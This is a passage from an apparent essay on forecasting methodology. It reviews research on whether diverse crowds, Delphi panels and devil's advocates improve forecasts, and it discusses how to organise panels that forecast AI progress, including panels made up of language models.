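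*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) warns that combining forecasts separately for each question can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose three panelists divide 100 percent among slow, moderate and fast AI progress, and each gives 80 percent to a different outcome and 10 percent to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10 percent, so the medians add up to only 30. The means do add up to 100, but each is about 33 percent, which hides the fact that every panelist is fairly sure of a different outcome. In this case, the individual forecasts are far more informative than the medians or the means.

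When the forecast is a date or a test score, the organiser should ask each member for probabilities over a range of values and publish the average of those distributions, which reflects both the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement. Publishing only their best guesses would leave out each member's uncertainty. If all the members name 2032 but each thinks any year from 2028 to 2045 is plausible, their best guesses have no spread.

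## Experiments that vary who is in the crowd

No method of combining forecasts can use a view that nobody on the panel holds, so an organiser still has to find people who forecast differently. Researchers have tested whether recruiting different kinds of people achieves this. They usually ask many people the same questions, group their answers into crowds of equal size but different make-up, and compare the crowds' errors.

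### Demographic groups

*Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (de Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) uses simulations and seven surveys to compare small socially mixed crowds with small uniform ones. It identifies three conditions for a mixed crowd to be more accurate: members' social identity must predict their judgments, the effect must be at least moderate in size, and the two social groups' average estimates must fall on opposite sides of the truth.

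A numerical example shows why all three matter. Suppose conservatives and liberals predict a candidate's share of the vote, and individual predictions typically differ from their own group's average by about 20 points. The table gives the typical error, in points, of a crowd of ten.

| Errors of the two groups' averages | Ten people from one group | Five from each group |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
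| +10 and −10 | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| +10 and +30 | 11.8 or 30.7 | 21.0 |

In the first row, the groups differ so little that the random errors of ten people outweigh the difference. In the second row, mixing the groups cuts the error nearly in half. The groups in the third row are just as far apart, but both are too high, so the mixed crowd's error falls between those of the two groups. An organiser who can't tell which group is better can avoid the worst result by mixing them, but won't get the best one.

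De Oliveira and Nisbett found that real judgments rarely met the three conditions. In direct comparisons, socially mixed crowds were typically wiser by a very small margin. Identity had a fair chance to affect the predictions they studied. According to their conference poster, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, people of different politics predicted vote shares in the Ohio presidential primary, and rival fans predicted the score of a football game between Ohio State and Michigan. At a festival, men and women predicted how many attendees would go to a female folk show.

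The poster also reports what other people expected. On the political questions, 58 percent thought a mixed crowd would be the most accurate, and only 18 percent correctly thought it would make no difference. De Oliveira and Nisbett then treated these people's guesses about how each group had answered as real answers. The guesses exaggerated how much identity biases people, but mixing the groups still didn't help with the political or sports questions. The error on Ted Cruz's vote share was 28.87 points for mixed crowds and 28.85 for uniform ones, as one would expect if the guesses for both groups were wrong in the same direction. Mixing only reduced the error on the folk show question, from 8.4 to 6.4.

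Diversity helps slightly less in a small crowd than in a large one. With 200 people instead of ten, the typical miss in the first row of the table would be 2.4 points for a uniform crowd and 1.4 for a mixed one. A survey of hundreds could therefore gain from group differences too small to matter on a panel of ten, but only if the groups err in opposite directions. The surveys also don't rule out that identity matters for other questions. In *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), a press release about the research, Nisbett says only that the link between demographics and numerical judgment is often weak.

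A student thesis by Baars measured error correlation in estimates from 162 people. Samples chosen to vary in one demographic characteristic at a time did not have significantly lower error correlations than uniform samples. The study is small, but it suggests why mixed crowds gained so little.

### Identical twins

In *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) looked for crowds that were as uniform as possible. Their 602 participants were all twins, with an average age of about 12 in the first study and 16 in the second. Each twin separately looked at photographs of nine jars and guessed how many candies were in each jar. The researchers then paired each twin with their co-twin, and also with every unrelated participant of the same twin type, and averaged the two guesses in each pair. The same people made up both sets of pairs, so differences in individual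 skill can't explain the result.

Among identical twins, unrelated pairs were slightly more accurate than related ones, by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. The related pairs' guesses were closer together, more strongly correlated, and less often on opposite sides of the true number. Among fraternal twins, who share on average half of their genetic variation, unrelated pairs had no significant advantage.

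The evidence that genes are responsible is less firm. It rests on the difference between identical and fraternal twins, which could easily have been due to chance in the first study. The difference was clearer in the second study, which was preregistered, but half of it arose because same-sex fraternal twins did better than unrelated pairs, which a theory of genetic diversity doesn't predict. Few organisers have identical twins on their panels, so the finding is more useful as a measure of how alike two people must be before averaging their guesses works noticeably less well.

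### Groups whose members interact

Unlike the people in these crowds, participants in *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) learned how others had answered. Its two web experiments had 2,240 participants, in groups made up entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans. They answered factual questions on which party loyalty tends to bias people. Inverse, a news site, gives the example of the American unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants then saw the average answer of others in their group and could revise their own.

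*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* reports in its summary that seeing answers only from their own party made people more accurate and brought the two parties closer together. Theories of polarisation predict instead that like-minded people will drive one another to extremes.

Exchanging answers doesn't automatically improve a group's average. Suppose three people estimate a rate that is actually 5 percent, and their answers are 5, 6 and 13, for a mean of 8. If all three move halfway towards the mean, it stays at 8. If only the third person does, it falls to about 7.2. The average improves when the people who are furthest off also move the most, and that doesn't always happen. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether exchange helped depended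 on how the first estimates were distributed, together with how much a few central people dominated the network.

Becker and colleagues had no mixed groups, so their experiments can't show whether Democrats and Republicans would have learned more from each other. Centola says in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that an earlier experiment with mixed networks improved both parties' understanding of contentious issues such as climate change. But if uniform groups improve too, a mixed panel that improves after exchanging views, or after structured rounds of feedback such as Delphi, doesn't prove that the mixture caused the improvement. To test that, an organiser would need to compare it with a uniform panel that went through the same exchange.

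A trading experiment made this comparison with ethnicity instead of politics. Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people in Southeast Asia and North America to ethnically mixed or uniform markets for imaginary property. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* reports that every trader had all the information needed to calculate the correct prices. Traders sat together briefly beforehand, then communicated only by buying and selling. According to *Hidden figures*, market prices fitted the true values 58 percent better in the mixed markets. In uniform markets, even skilled traders often bought and sold above the true value, and traders accepted speculative prices more readily than in mixed markets.

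Random assignment makes this the best evidence here that social diversity can itself improve accuracy. The improvement in the mixed markets didn't depend on anyone knowing something the others didn't. The most likely explanation is that people trusted strangers' prices less and relied more on their own calculations. If so, a panel that collects forecasts before members see each other's numbers should already have most of the benefit.

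In the largest study of political mixing, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined about 233,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), according to how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They defined an article's "polarization" as the variance of its editors' scores. A computer program graded the articles' quality in six classes, from "stub" to "featured article".

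Articles with more polarized editors were better in all three subjects. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about two for the others. One unit is a very large change, equal to the difference between editors with identical politics and editors split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. Taken at face value, the estimate for political articles implies that an increase of 0.04 multiplies the odds by about 1.12.

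This study measured the quality of encyclopedia articles, not the accuracy of forecasts. Its measures were rough. The researchers' scale had a correlation of 0.35 with party identification among the 28 American editors whose survey answers they could compare with it. The program picked the right grade 63 percent of the time. Editors chose what to work on, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assigned teams might not show the same pattern.

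Mixing may have helped by changing how editors argued on the articles' discussion pages. Polarized teams argued at greater length but less abusively, kept to fewer topics, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. Balance also seems to have mattered. Some editors described fighting alone against a like-minded group, and such conflicts were more bitter and often ended in bans. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Teplitskiy attributed the larger effect on political articles to "task relevance", the idea that a difference between people helps only where it bears on the task.

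Wikipedia's editors can also delete a bad sentence and keep a good one, so their work is more like the search for a better engine design in Hong and Page's model than like averaging forecasts.

### Local knowledge and academic disciplines

People who deal with different parts of the same system should know different things about it. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, tested this by pooling fishery stakeholders' ideas of how the fish, the environment and human activity affect one another. Groups that mixed several types of stakeholder produced more complex models than less varied groups, and their models agreed more closely with those of scientific experts.

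Diversity helps more when a group pools causal models than when it averages numbers. If one member knows that warmer water affects the prey, and another knows how anglers respond to a catch limit, the group's model can include both links. Adding links indiscriminately would make the model too complicated, and Aminpour and colleagues stress that a good method of combining the models is needed to keep them simple. The greater weakness is that nobody checked the models against what later happened to the fish. The result shows only that mixed groups came closer to the experts, who might share an error. An AI panel tested in a similar way would score well for agreeing with AI researchers, even though the point of mixing the panel was to find out what those researchers had missed.

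*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared professionals' forecasts with outcomes. Teams of social, behavioural and data scientists predicted monthly figures for up to 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. Every team received the same data on past months. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the 12 months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months, using more recent data.

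The scientists did not do well against simple methods. The organisers compared them with the historical average, a straight trend line and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen in the past. The scientists' average forecast beat all three methods on only one of the 12 trends in the first tournament and on five in the second. The organisers also asked 802 members of the public to forecast the first year. The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the 12 trends.

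The paper supports mixed panels much less than its abstract suggests. The abstract lists being interdisciplinary among the traits of more accurate teams, but when the organisers considered all the teams' characteristics and strategies together, only using simpler statistical models and having taken part in earlier forecasting tournaments had more than a negligible effect. Teams also chose their own members, so even a larger effect from mixing disciplines might have come from the sort of researcher who seeks out colleagues in other fields. And each team submitted one joint forecast, so the tournaments didn't test averaging separate forecasts from different disciplines.

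Teams that used past data made more accurate forecasts than those that relied on theory or intuition alone. In both tournaments, the choice of approach accounted for nearly 10% of the variation in accuracy, while the mix of disciplines accounted for less than 1%. All the trends were American, but having a US-based scientist on the team made no significant difference to accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for organisers who want to recruit abroad, though it doesn't show that doing so improves accuracy.

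Many of the teams' forecasts also erred in the same way, starting from the last figures before the pandemic took hold and underestimating how much would change. As a result, errors in the first tournament were larger for the first six months than for the following six, when several trends began to return to normal. More recent data helped teams that took part in both tournaments, whose errors for the same six months were about 22 percent smaller in the second.

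### Intuition and careful thought

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, changed how people thought instead of choosing different people. They randomly told participants either to reason carefully and ignore their first impressions, or to follow their intuition and answer within a few seconds. A third group received neither instruction. They then formed crowds from each group alone, as well as mixed crowds drawn half from the analytical group and half from the intuitive one.

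The experiments had 152, 98 and 3,695 participants. The table shows errors for the largest crowds in each.

| Task | Crowd size | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of historical events, years off | 48 | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Weights of people in photographs, pounds off | 30 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| World Cup matches, Brier score | 31 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

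The half-and-half crowd was the most accurate every time. In the photograph task, intuitive individuals were less accurate than analytical ones (typically 39 pounds off, compared with 32), yet replacing half of an analytical crowd with intuitive members reduced its error by 27 percent. If both groups had always been wrong in the same direction, the mixed crowd's error would have been about 30 pounds, halfway between the errors of the all-intuitive and all-analytical crowds. It was less than 20, so the two groups' averages must often have fallen on opposite sides of the true weight.

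As the theory requires, errors were less correlated between an analytical and an intuitive participant than between two participants of the same type. On historical dates, the average error correlation was 0.18 between two analytical participants, 0.07 between two intuitive ones and −0.03 between one of each. On football, the figures were 0.79, 0.83 and 0.41. Keck and Tang measured the football errors against bookmakers' odds rather than the results, which avoids the correlation that arises when an upset surprises all forecasters.

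Football was the only task that involved forecasting, and the gain from mixing was smallest there. The mixed crowd's Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, was 0.69. That is slightly worse than the 0.67 anyone would always get by giving each outcome a one-third chance. Mixing therefore improved a badly calibrated crowd only to roughly the level of someone who knows nothing about football.

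These effects are surprisingly large for a change of instructions among people who saw the same photographs. Keck and Tang say they did not directly observe what participants did differently, such as which rules or facts they used. An organiser shouldn't count on a gain of this size until another team replicates the result. Keck and Tang also expect intuition to be harmful where a task needs formal logic, because the intuitive answers could be too inaccurate to be worth including.

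### Which differences changed the errors

Keck and Tang suggest that their results differ from de Oliveira and Nisbett's because they changed people's thinking directly, whereas people from different demographic groups often don't think differently about the question. The other studies mostly fit this explanation. Stakeholders who knew different parts of a fishery produced different models. When scientists all received the same monthly data, mixing disciplines hardly improved their forecasts.

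In many of these tasks, the shared error came from the evidence people saw rather than from who they were. Everyone can underestimate how full a jar is, and every team's data in the first tournament ended in March 2020. A mixed crowd with the same evidence has much the same problem as a uniform one. This is another reason to prioritize giving AI panelists different evidence over giving them different job titles.

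Political and ethnic differences seem to have worked in another way, by changing how people treated one another's contributions.

A pilot survey can show in advance how much a given mixture could help. By the diversity prediction theorem, an evenly mixed panel has a lower expected squared error than a panel of the same size drawn from only one of the two groups, chosen by coin toss. If forecasts vary equally within each group, the difference is exactly the square of half the gap between the groups' average forecasts. If economists give an event an average probability of 20 percent and computer scientists 30 percent, mixing them improves the expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025, whether or not the event occurs. If the averages are 20 and 60 percent, the improvement is 0.04, which is well worth having. The organiser needs outcomes only to learn whether the mixed panel also beats the better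 of the two groups.

### From candy jars to AI forecasts

Most of these tasks had answers that already existed, and participants had seen or read something relevant. A question about AI in 2035 depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a war over chip factories or a new training method. The Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments come closest to such questions, but they covered only a year, and many more unexpected events can happen in ten.

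Intuition may also not work as well for forecasting AI as for forecasting football, because it draws mostly on direct experience. A football fan has watched hundreds of matches, but nobody has lived through the arrival of human-level AI. People who use current models all day might have a useful sense of what next year's models will be like, but a quick guess about AI's effect on wages in 2040 is more likely to reflect films and headlines.

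On the other hand, the weak results for demographic groups could understate how much professional differences matter on AI questions. Rival fans differed little about a football score, but if experts from different fields disagree by decades about AI, a mixed panel would easily meet the first two of de Oliveira and Nisbett's conditions. No one would know whether it met the third, that the groups err in opposite directions, until the questions resolved.

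Even then, few of the tests would be independent, because many long-range AI questions depend on the pace of progress. If that pace falls between what the skeptics and the enthusiasts expect, mixing them will help on nearly every question, but it will fail on nearly all of them if progress is faster than both groups expect.

Unlike a question about the number of candies in a jar, a long-range question can be asked again as evidence arrives. In the Forecasting Collaborative's second tournament, teams that updated their old forecasts and teams that had just joined were about equally accurate. Both had six more months of data than the original forecasts used, and both did much better. An organiser with a limited budget might therefore gain more from surveying an ordinary panel twice a year than from assembling an unusually varied one once.

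## Delphi panels and the fate of minority views

An organiser can also question a panel again straight away, after showing the members how the others answered. Someone who was wrong may then learn from someone who was right, but a correct minority view may also disappear before the organiser combines the forecasts. The best-known way to run such an exchange is the Delphi method, which originated at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute where Dalkey and Helmer worked. Their 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describes the method's purpose as obtaining a group's "most reliable opinion consensus". An organiser who has recruited people because they disagree should be careful with a method designed to produce consensus.

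### The procedure

The organiser of a Delphi panel recruits people who know something about the subject. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that panels have ranged from fewer than 10 people to more than 100, with sizes chosen mostly for practical reasons. Each member answers a questionnaire alone. The organiser then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Members answer again and may keep or change their first answers. Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, while others continue until the answers hardly change or until enough members agree. The combined forecast is the median or mean of the final answers.

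Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains these features as remedies for the faults of committees. Anonymity protects members, and a written summary cuts out irrelevant discussion. Because the combined forecast is a statistic, members don't have to agree with it and may still be far apart in the last round.

An early version of the Delphi method asked more of dissenters than of other panelists. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a series of four questionnaires that invited anyone outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answer. Those in the middle half could repeat their number without giving a reason. If the outliers know something the others don't, this rule brings it to everyone's attention. But it also makes moving towards the middle the easiest way to get through the next questionnaire.

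### Converging on the wrong answer

Suppose seven panelists forecast the best AI model's score on a new test. After seeing the median, each moves their forecast halfway towards it. The model later scores 70.

| Round | Forecasts | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 55, 80 | 60 points | 40 | 43.6 |
| Second | 30, 35, 37.5, 40, 42.5, 47.5, 60 | 30 points | 40 | 41.8 |

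The range has halved, but the median is still 30 points too low. The mean is slightly worse because the panelist who said 80 moved furthest. The range of first-round forecasts included the eventual score of 70, but the highest second-round forecast is 60. To anyone who saw only the second round, the panel would seem much surer of its answer than it had reason to be.

The members nevertheless become more accurate on average. Their average squared error falls from 1,025 to 878, while the squared error of their mean forecast rises from 698 to 796. By the diversity prediction theorem, the difference between these two errors equals the variance of the members' forecasts, which has shrunk to a quarter of what it was. Evidence that Delphi made the members more accurate is therefore not evidence that it improved the combined forecast.

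Dalkey points out that the median can't change unless someone's estimate crosses it. The mean usually improves if the accurate members keep their estimates while the others revise theirs, as with the three people estimating a rate. Here the panelist who said 80 was the most accurate of the seven. If that panelist had kept the same estimate while the others revised theirs, the mean would have risen to 44.6.

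### Accuracy compared with averages and discussion

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the studies comparing Delphi with other methods. In 12 studies, Delphi was more accurate than combining the answers of people who hadn't interacted. It was less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

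If Delphi and plain combination were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1.3 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 22 percent for the 5 to 1 result, so the evidence against discussion is much weaker. Both figures assume that the studies were independent and that researchers published disappointing results as readily as good ones. A count of wins also doesn't measure the size of the gains.

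Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original, for instance in the panelists' expertise and the feedback they get. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that reports of the few existing tests often omit their conditions. That makes it hard to tell which part of the procedure improves accuracy.

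In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND ran experiments using a task very different from forecasting AI. Students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After they saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Dalkey didn't find the improvement particularly impressive.

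He also describes Campbell's test on actual forecasts, in which graduate students predicted 16 economic indices over a short period. The Delphi groups did better on 13, and groups free to use any method did better on two. This task is closer to what an AI panel does. But economic indices tend to rise and fall together, so the 15 decided cases amount to far fewer independent tests.

The feedback increased agreement among members more than it increased their accuracy. In the first round, the spread of answers correlated weakly with the error of the median (0.26), much as it does among economists forecasting American output. In the second round, the group's error was larger for a given amount of spread. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged more than the gain in accuracy justified. An organiser who wants to use disagreement as a measure of uncertainty should therefore take it from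 the first round. Dalkey also found that when a group was already very accurate, further change tended to make it worse.

### What members should see between rounds

A median shows a dissenter that others disagree but not why. Dalkey ran two experiments in which panel members also saw each other's reasons, and neither showed that the reasons improved accuracy. The first had no comparison group, and its answers were most accurate in the second round and deteriorated afterwards. In the second experiment, a group that exchanged reasons improved no more than one that saw only the statistics.

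I would expect reasons to matter more to a panel on AI, though Dalkey's results don't show it.

Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have little to tell each other. But on an AI forecasting panel, an economist may know how slowly firms reorganise, and a programmer may have tested a model that the others have only read about.

Bolger and colleagues asked 252 people ten yes-or-no forecasting questions about real near-term events. After each answer, participants read 6 to 18 other people's answers and reasons, always two to one against their own view, and could then revise. Some participants saw one reason for each side, repeated in different versions, and others saw three different reasons for each side. More varied reasons didn't by themselves make people more likely to change their minds. The size of the simulated group affected how often people changed their answers, but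 not whether the changes made them more accurate.

This design is good for studying influence but less good for judging Delphi as a whole. Two participants who gave opposite answers to the same question would both have seen a majority against them, so the majority contained no information about who was right. In a real panel of people with independent evidence, the majority would contain some of that information.

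Dalkey suggested a weaker kind of feedback, in which the organiser tells each member only their own percentile among the answers. A member could learn, for example, that 90 percent of the panel had given a lower number. This might still prompt members to reconsider, without giving them the median as a target.

### How minority views disappear

Because Delphi panels are anonymous, members can't see who holds a minority view, but they can see how few people hold it. In Dalkey's experiments, members whose answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and tended to change them by more. Distance from the true answer had a much smaller effect. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research in social psychology that Delphi panel members are still under pressure to agree, both because they want to fit in and because they treat other people's agreement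 as evidence.

If the other panellists all relied on the same evidence, a dissenter who gives way to them adopts their shared error. In the earlier panel, nine people said 20 percent and two said 90, for a mean of 33 percent. If the two dissenters move halfway towards the median, to 55 percent, the mean falls to 26 percent. An organiser who chose the mean to preserve the dissenters' influence would then lose half of that influence before combining the forecasts.

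Confidence is a poor guide to which dissenters deserve attention. Bolger and Wright warn that it may reflect a panelist's status rather than expertise. In an experiment by Bolger and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but initial confidence didn't predict who would change. The dissenters who remain after several rounds may therefore be the least willing to reconsider, and not necessarily the best informed. Dalkey did find that a group's average self-rated competence helped show which questions it had answered well, but that average can't identify which member to believe.

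Panelists who drop out can also make agreement look stronger. If the panelist who said 80 in the seven-person example leaves after the first round and the others move as before, the range shrinks to 17.5 points and the mean falls to 38.8, but part of that change comes from the missing answer. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who stayed with those of the panelists who left.

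Dropout can be considerable even in a short study. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, invited 203 experts to a two-round study of European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round, and only 12 of those answered the second. Seven newcomers joined the second round, and their answers didn't differ systematically from those of the returning members. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown, and the comparison didn't cover the ten who left.

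Finally, an organiser who stops only when members agree will keep questioning a divided panel until some of them give way. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that defining consensus purely as numerical agreement can suppress dissent. Such a definition can also make a panel appear to agree when it doesn't. Ojanen and colleagues added together neighbouring answers on a five-point scale and called a total above 80 percent high consensus. When they asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years, 41 percent of the experts answered "unlikely" and another 41 percent chose the neutral midpoint. The combined 82 percent counted as high consensus, even though half of those experts had not leaned either way.

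*AI-Delphi* (Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) defines consensus in a way that better preserves minority views. A panel reaches consensus when its answers stop changing between rounds, even if members still disagree, so a panel split seven to three could finish with that split intact. This definition doesn't preserve the original views of members who changed their minds in the second round, so everyone's first answers are still worth keeping.

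### Designs that keep disagreement

In a policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, the organiser tries to find out where experts disagree and why, without aiming for consensus. Ojanen and colleagues used this method with a panel of policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and a few people from industry. They asked for comments on every question and didn't show the panel the detailed first-round results, so members had no median to move towards.

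They also asked separately how likely and how desirable each development was. 28 percent of the experts thought robust global governance of AI was likely by the end of the decade, but 86 percent thought it desirable. Asking both questions is a simple precaution for any forecasting panel, because members who hope for an outcome can say so without raising their estimate of its probability.

The experts gave similar ratings of AI's risks, but their comments showed that some were worried about harm to society in the near and medium term and others about long-term threats to human existence. An organiser who saw only the ratings would have thought they agreed. Sarma and colleagues call for this kind of detail in their RAND review, arguing that structured disagreement matters more than consensus because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

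A policy Delphi isn't designed to produce accurate forecasts, and this one gives little to score, because panelists used terms like "unlikely" instead of probabilities and no outcome can prove a neutral answer wrong. Ojanen and colleagues note that later events have matched some of the panel's expectations, such as the lack of concrete restrictions on large models, but they calculated no accuracy scores.

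The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant for numerical forecasts. Each member first studies the question and gives a private estimate, usually with a lower and upper bound. Members then see the anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to compare evidence and settle what the question means. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. Members can learn from the discussion without having to agree on a number.

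One of Dalkey's experiments followed a similar sequence. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a final private answer. The anonymous feedback improved the overall median on eight questions and made it worse on four. The discussion improved it on nine and made it worse on eight. So discussion doesn't always help, even when people answer privately afterwards, although a trained facilitator and better-informed members might have made it more useful. Any organiser who uses the protocol can check whether discussion helped by scoring the private estimates made before and after it.

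### Delphi studies of AI

Most Delphi studies of AI are about its use in particular sectors, such as healthcare, education and manufacturing. Ojanen and colleagues, who refer to a 2025 review of such studies by Alon and colleagues, found few if any on how to govern AI.

In a much larger study published in June 2026, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026) and from industry, academia, government and the community (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports their judgments of 24 risks. They judged that 18 of these had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025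 and 2030 if the world carries on as usual. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five.

Evaluators could eventually score these forecasts, because the study gives examples of what counts as catastrophic: more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Scoring them will still be difficult. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent, but the risks overlap, and a single cyberattack could count under several of them. Evaluators would also have to decide whether AI had caused the harm and whether the world had carried on as usual.

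Nóbrega and colleagues replaced the experts with ChatGPT. They had it answer as well-known people, including the economist Thomas Piketty and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, on the future of work between 2030 and 2060 and on higher education in Brazil. One of the people it imitated checked the answers given in his name and agreed with 85 percent of them, which is evidence of how well ChatGPT imitated him but not of whether the forecasts are accurate. The researchers also argue that a single model can supply varied views by imitating different people, but thousands of economic personas produced nearly identical forecasts, which suggests otherwise.

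*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a panel of language models with another model as mediator. After each round, the mediator sends the panel summary statistics and the main arguments for higher and for lower values, without identifying who made them. A good argument from one member can then get as much space as an argument from nine, though the panel can still see from the statistics which side is larger. For the second round of their experiment, Schneider and Schramm instructed each model to weigh the others' evidence but not to feel obliged to change its forecast.

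Panels of language models make it affordable to test whether a mixed membership helps a Delphi panel. Bolger and colleagues estimate that a conventional experiment needs about 60 groups of each kind to detect a moderate effect. Comparing mixed panels of nine with uniform panels of nine would therefore take 1,080 people, far more AI experts than anyone is likely to recruit. Language models can fill that many places, but the result might not hold for people, who may have other reasons for giving way to a majority. With human experts, it is more practical to keep the first-round forecasts and score them alongside the final ones. This comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the mixture, but it would show whether the combined forecast had improved between rounds.

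## Red teams, devil's advocates and adversarial collaboration

In a Delphi panel, a dissenter has to hold out against the majority round after round. An organiser can instead make opposition part of the procedure. The easiest way is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against whatever the panel is inclined to conclude. It takes more work to give a rival team the same evidence and have it write its own forecast. The organiser can also bring in people who really disagree for an adversarial collaboration. People call both devil's advocates and rival teams "red teams", but a devil's advocate may not believe the argument and usually doesn't produce a forecast that can be scored.

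### Assigned and sincere dissent

Most experiments on assigned dissent come from research on business strategy. In dialectical inquiry, which Mason studied in 1969, someone identifies the assumptions behind a plan and builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and managers then debate the two. A devil's advocate only has to criticise the original plan. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these methods. The case and field studies, mostly of practising managers, support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments, mostly on students, favour devil's advocacy. A case study can't show what the same managers would have decided without the debate, so the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect.

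Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments also favoured devil's advocacy. People who received a critique along with an expert's recommendation did better than people who received only the recommendation. Dialectical inquiry had no such clear advantage. But the experiments measured performance in different ways, including judges' ratings of business recommendations and the accuracy of predictions.

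The experiments on prediction are the most relevant to a forecasting panel. In each of many trials, a participant sees several indicators and predicts a number that depends on them. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the earlier findings from this design equivocal. Their own results suggested that the order in which participants saw the material might matter. If so, a critique could seem effective merely because it came last. The evidence that a devil's advocate improves accuracy is therefore weaker than the overall verdict on devil's advocacy suggests.

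Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to differ from it, or unknown. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the three. Even an advocate who believed the assigned position was less effective, perhaps because the others treated the argument as a performance. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their initial view. If that happens on a forecasting panel, an assigned skeptic could make members more confident in a forecast they should have doubted.

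Assigning someone to dissent may still help when people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when their members had started with different preferences and one member also played devil's advocate.

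Other experimenters gave each group member some facts that the others lacked, so that the group could find the best option only by pooling them. In *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, groups with a dissenting minority considered more of these facts, but the results only partly supported the expectation that they would also make better decisions. Groups whose members all preferred different options did better on both counts than groups with a single minority view. This supports including people with different views on a panel whose members talk to one another. But the experimenters ensured that each group collectively had the facts it needed, which nobody can guarantee for a panel forecasting AI in 2035.

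None of these experiments shows that dissent makes probability forecasts more accurate. A panel that thinks of twelve ways its forecast could fail, instead of four, still has to decide how much to change its probability.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts assess Soviet military power from the same classified evidence that the agency's analysts used. "Team B" usually means one of the three outside panels, the one on Soviet strategic objectives, chaired by the historian Richard Pipes. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. This made the exercise as a whole more ideologically diverse without adding diversity within Team B.

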